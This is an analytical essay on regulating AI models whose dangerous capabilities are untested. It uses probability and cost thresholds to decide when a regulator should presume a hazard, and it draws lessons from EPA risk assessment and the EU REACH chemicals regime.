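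The regulator can work out in advance how good the test has to be. The largest acceptable chance of missing the capability is C ÷ H divided by the starting odds. For a starting probability of 20%, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so the test may miss the capability at most 0.02 ÷ 0.25 = 8% of the time:

| Probability before the test | How often the test must reveal the capability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62% |
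| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 98% |

Several weak tests can replace a strong one if their errors are independent. If three tests each detect a capability 60% of the time when it is present, all three miss it 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, which would be low enough for a starting probability of 20%. But if the same poor prompt or missing tool weakens all three, they are hardly better than one.

This arithmetic partly supports critics of strict rules. If Righetti is right that a model that fails a biology question set is also unlikely to help a novice make a weapon, a cheap test could lift the presumption for many weaker models, provided the testers did not count refusals as failures.

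The arithmetic also shows why the developer should not decide whether a test is good enough. If C is $10 million, H is $500 million and the regulator accepts the weak test, the developer avoids the safeguards for 88 models in 100 and saves an average of $8.8 million per model. The eight missed hazards cost about $40 million per model, averaged over all 100, and most of that cost falls on other people.

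### When silence matters

In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, a developer's silence suggests that its model is hazardous, but how strongly depends on how many developers of harmless models also stay silent. Suppose again that 20 models in 100 are hazardous and that none of their developers publishes a test. If the developers of half the 80 harmless models also publish nothing, because of haste or cost, a model without a published test has a 20 in 60, or 33%, chance of being hazardous. If no developer publishes a test, the chance remains 20%.

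Both figures are far above 2%, so the presumption for a frontier model does not depend on treating the developer's silence as evidence. It is enough that the capability was fairly likely beforehand and that no good test has lowered that probability. This helps the case for presuming untested AI capabilities, because a developer that has run no tests may not know whether its model has the capability.

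For weaker models, the case for presuming a capability depends more on how strongly a developer's silence suggests a hazard. With a starting probability of 1%, a regulator should presume the capability only if developers of hazardous models are at least twice as likely to stay silent as developers of harmless ones. There is little reason to think they are when a small company publishes nothing because nobody asked it to. A missing test should therefore have no consequence for a model that is plainly far behind the frontier.

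### Untested chemicals in the United States

The calculation needs a starting probability, and chemical regulators have faced the same problem. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses risk, found that the agency in effect treated chemicals without adequate toxicity data as harmless. Its air, drinking-water and hazardous-waste programmes handled these chemicals as though their risks required no regulatory action. When the evidence on whether a chemical causes cancer was inadequate, EPA assigned it no cancer potency, so it added nothing to the calculated risk.

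EPA's treatment of other diseases had the odd result that the chemicals with the poorest evidence could end up with no limit. EPA normally allowed for gaps in the evidence by multiplying uncertainty factors, which lowered the dose it considered safe. If the gaps called for a combined factor above 3,000, it set no safe dose. At a polluted site with dozens of chemicals, the few that scientists had studied therefore determined the estimated risk. A manufacturer could also appear to have reduced the danger by replacing a studied solvent with an untested one.

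An AI system card with no biology results can mislead in the same way if readers compare it with a card that reports a worrying result. The National Research Council recommended replacing such hidden assumptions with explicit ones. Under its proposal, EPA would start with the full range of potencies among tested chemicals and allow some probability that an untested chemical's potency is zero. It would then narrow the range using the chemical's structure and short-term tests.

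This suggests a way to set the starting probability for an AI model. If 8 of 40 comparable models with valid tests had the capability, the regulator could start at 20%, then adjust for training compute and general benchmark scores. The National Research Council also warned that if scientists mostly tested chemicals that already looked dangerous, risk estimates based on the tested group would be too high for the rest. The same bias would apply to AI, because developers have most reason to test their strongest models. The council expected its scheme to take 10 to 20 years to implement fully, and AI models change much faster than chemicals do.

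EPA has since made some of its assumptions explicit. In November 2025 it published the default values it uses for new chemicals when companies supply no information or cannot document what they supply, according to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025). The values cover matters such as container type and the residue left in equipment, so they fill gaps about workers' exposure and releases to the environment, which are easier to estimate than toxicity.

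### "No data, no market"

REACH avoids the need to guess how dangerous an untested substance is. Article 5, "No data, no market", prohibits companies from making a substance in the EU or selling it there unless they have registered it as the regulation requires. To register a substance, companies must submit data, and they must submit more as the quantity passes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

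A comparable AI rule would keep an untested model off the market, which costs more than adding safeguards. Suppose that delaying the model costs $100 million, that safeguards cost $10 million, and that either would prevent $500 million of harm if the model is hazardous. A ban is then justified if the probability of hazard is above 100 ÷ 600, or 17%, and safeguards are justified if it is above 2%. If the probability is 9%, the regulator should require safeguards but allow the release. A ban makes sense only for models more likely to be hazardous, or where no safeguard would work.

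Anthropic's draft bill would set an even higher bar by requiring the government to prove an imminent risk of mass harm before blocking a release. The formula partly supports this. Blocking a release is costly and may deprive many people of something useful, so it should take stronger evidence than requiring classifiers does. But that doesn't justify letting a developer release an untested model without safeguards.

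The record of REACH suggests that a strict rule may be much looser in practice. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that the European Chemicals Agency made 214 compliance checks in 2025 and sent 208 requests for more safety data. The agency judged 70% of the 241 replies it received that year sufficient and urged national authorities to act on the rest. The consultancy CIRS, in *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers*, explains that the agency cannot itself remove a substance from the market after a failed check. These products can therefore stay on sale while the authorities pursue the missing data.

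Some companies skip registration. Textination's *One out of three of substances in mixtures* reports that inspectors in 29 European countries carried out 2,603 checks on imports and found that a third of the substances they examined in mixtures had no registration. The inspectors chose which imports to check, so the rate across all imports may be much lower. Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, by the national safety regulator, HSE, says that most registrations submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data because Britain allows long transition periods.

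An AI rule that accepted a registration or a system card without checking the tests behind it would have the same weakness. Presuming a capability depends less on prompt inspections, because the safeguards apply until the developer submits adequate evidence, but someone still has to check that the developer has applied them.

### Caution on top of caution

Regulators can overstate a hazard enormously by making a cautious choice at every step. In *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 critique of American cancer regulation, Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a risk estimate that multiplies five independent factors. If the regulator doubles each one for safety, the result is 32 times too high. They also cite a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which choosing between two values for each of three factors changed the estimated risk 35,000-fold.

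Uneven exaggeration can also put risks in the wrong order. If chemical A is twice as dangerous as B, but a regulator overstates A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and the regulator restricts the safer chemical.

The same thing could happen to an AI model. Suppose the best estimates are a starting probability of 10%, a test that reveals the capability 90% of the time, and H equal to 25 times C. After a negative result the probability is 1.1%, below the bar of 3.8%, so the capability should not be presumed. A cautious official raises the starting probability to 20%, lowers the test's detection rate to 80%, and doubles H. The probability is now 4.8%, above the new bar of 2%, so the capability is presumed. Each change looks modest, but together they shift the comparison by a factor of nine.

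Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that scientists report the average risk, weighted by the probability of each estimate, and that policymakers decide separately how much to spend on reducing it. The formula for the presumption already works this way, provided that p is a best estimate and all the caution goes into H. A default that combined a fast doubling time, the highest of several readings and the next threshold up would not, because it would add caution to the estimate three times. Naam argues that benchmark trends overstate what models can do in real work, which is another reason to apply caution only once.

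Their objection also applies to using the worst result. They note that if regulators always rely on the most sensitive animal species, a chemical tested on more species looks more dangerous. If each AI test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that runs ten has a 40% chance of at least one. A rule based on the worst result would penalise the most thorough developers, unless all developers had to run the same tests.

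It is unclear whether regulators are overcautious in general. Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, by the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, disputes Congress's view that risk experts exaggerate. Some risk estimates can stack cautious assumptions while others miss hazards, as with EPA's untested chemicals.

### "Cannot rule out" without end

No developer can try every prompt and tool, and the detection rate a test needs rises as models improve, from 92% when the starting probability that a model has the capability is 20% to 98% when it is 50%. If only a perfect test could lift the presumption, developers could not rebut it in practice, and it would resemble the irrebuttable rule that was struck down in *Schaefer Kalk*.

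US chemicals regulation offers a bad precedent and a good one. In 2009, EPA still had not finished the assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene that it began in the 1980s. The National Research Council blamed much of the delay in such assessments on long arguments over whether the data justified departing from a default.

Default values worked better for pesticides. A 1996 law requires an extra tenfold safety factor to protect children unless EPA has enough evidence for a different figure. EPA wrote a procedure for weighing that evidence, and it found the extra factor unnecessary in 48 of the 59 cases a later review examined. The National Research Council thought some of the procedure's criteria were too vague, but companies were evidently able to satisfy the regulator under them. The council recommended that EPA abandon a default when the alternative is "clearly superior", and that it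 set specific criteria for each kind of gap that defaults fill.

For AI, the regulator could publish the required detection rate, the number of attempts and the acceptable tools before testing begins. This would work only for hazards where it is reasonably clear how the harm would happen. Cohere's complaint about immature methods is fair for some other hazards. If nobody can describe what a reassuring result would look like, the developer has no way to rebut a presumption, and the regulator should fund research on a test before imposing the presumption.

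### Who bears the cost

A trial that costs $2 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. REACH reduces this problem by requiring less data for chemicals made or imported in smaller quantities, and it exempts polymers from registration. Tonnage is a reasonable guide to how many people might be exposed to a chemical. A developer's size is a much weaker guide to what its model can do, so an AI rule should exempt weak models through a benchmark screen like METR's. A small developer with a very capable model would still face the full cost, and it might need public funding or access to a government laboratory for the tests.

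Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so presuming the capability amounts to a ban on open release. The bar for open-weight developers should therefore be closer to the 17% in the example than to 2%. But if H rises from $500 million to $2 billion because the files can't be recalled, the bar falls back to about 5%. An open model that trails others already available for download adds little harm, so its developers should rarely have to presume the capability.

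### Lost defensive uses

A model that can find flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them. Huber warns in the 1983 essay *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that regulation may block changes that would reduce risk, leaving people with greater existing hazards. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that new products must be shown to be safe, while the risks of the older products they would replace often go unassessed.

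Lost defensive work therefore belongs in C. If the safeguards cost $10 million and also prevent $90 million worth of security work, C is $100 million and the bar is 17%. If letting vetted security professionals keep access preserves four fifths of that work, C falls to $28 million and the bar to about 5%. Vetting helps defenders and also makes a presumption easier to justify. It helps less with defenders who are hard to vet, such as volunteers who maintain free software.

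A regulator must also estimate the benefits as carefully as the hazards. When EPA reduced lead in petrol in 1985, critics warned that the change might increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk using its usual cautious assumptions, but for lead it had counted only effects documented near existing exposure levels. This difference did not matter because EPA put the benzene cases from service stations at fewer than four a year and thought that less lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. If the estimates had been closer, the uneven treatment could have blocked the safer policy.

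### A warning on every model

A regulator with a 2% threshold would presume that some models have a capability when there is only a 2% chance that they do. People who read "presumed hazardous" as a finding would soon learn that it is usually wrong. The likely response, as Nichols and Zeckhauser describe it, is that policymakers discount inflated estimates and fall back on short-term political pressures. If every new model received the same warning, the label would also stop helping customers, insurers and security teams distinguish between models.

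The regulator can limit this by keeping a model's legal treatment separate from the description of its capabilities. Two models might need the same safeguards, one because testers found the capability and the other because nobody tested for it. A public register could give the reason for each presumption, the estimated probability and the test that would lift it, much as an EU emissions report identifies which tonnes come from surrogate data. It would also record changes in the reason, such as OpenAI's move from saying that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra to confirming one.
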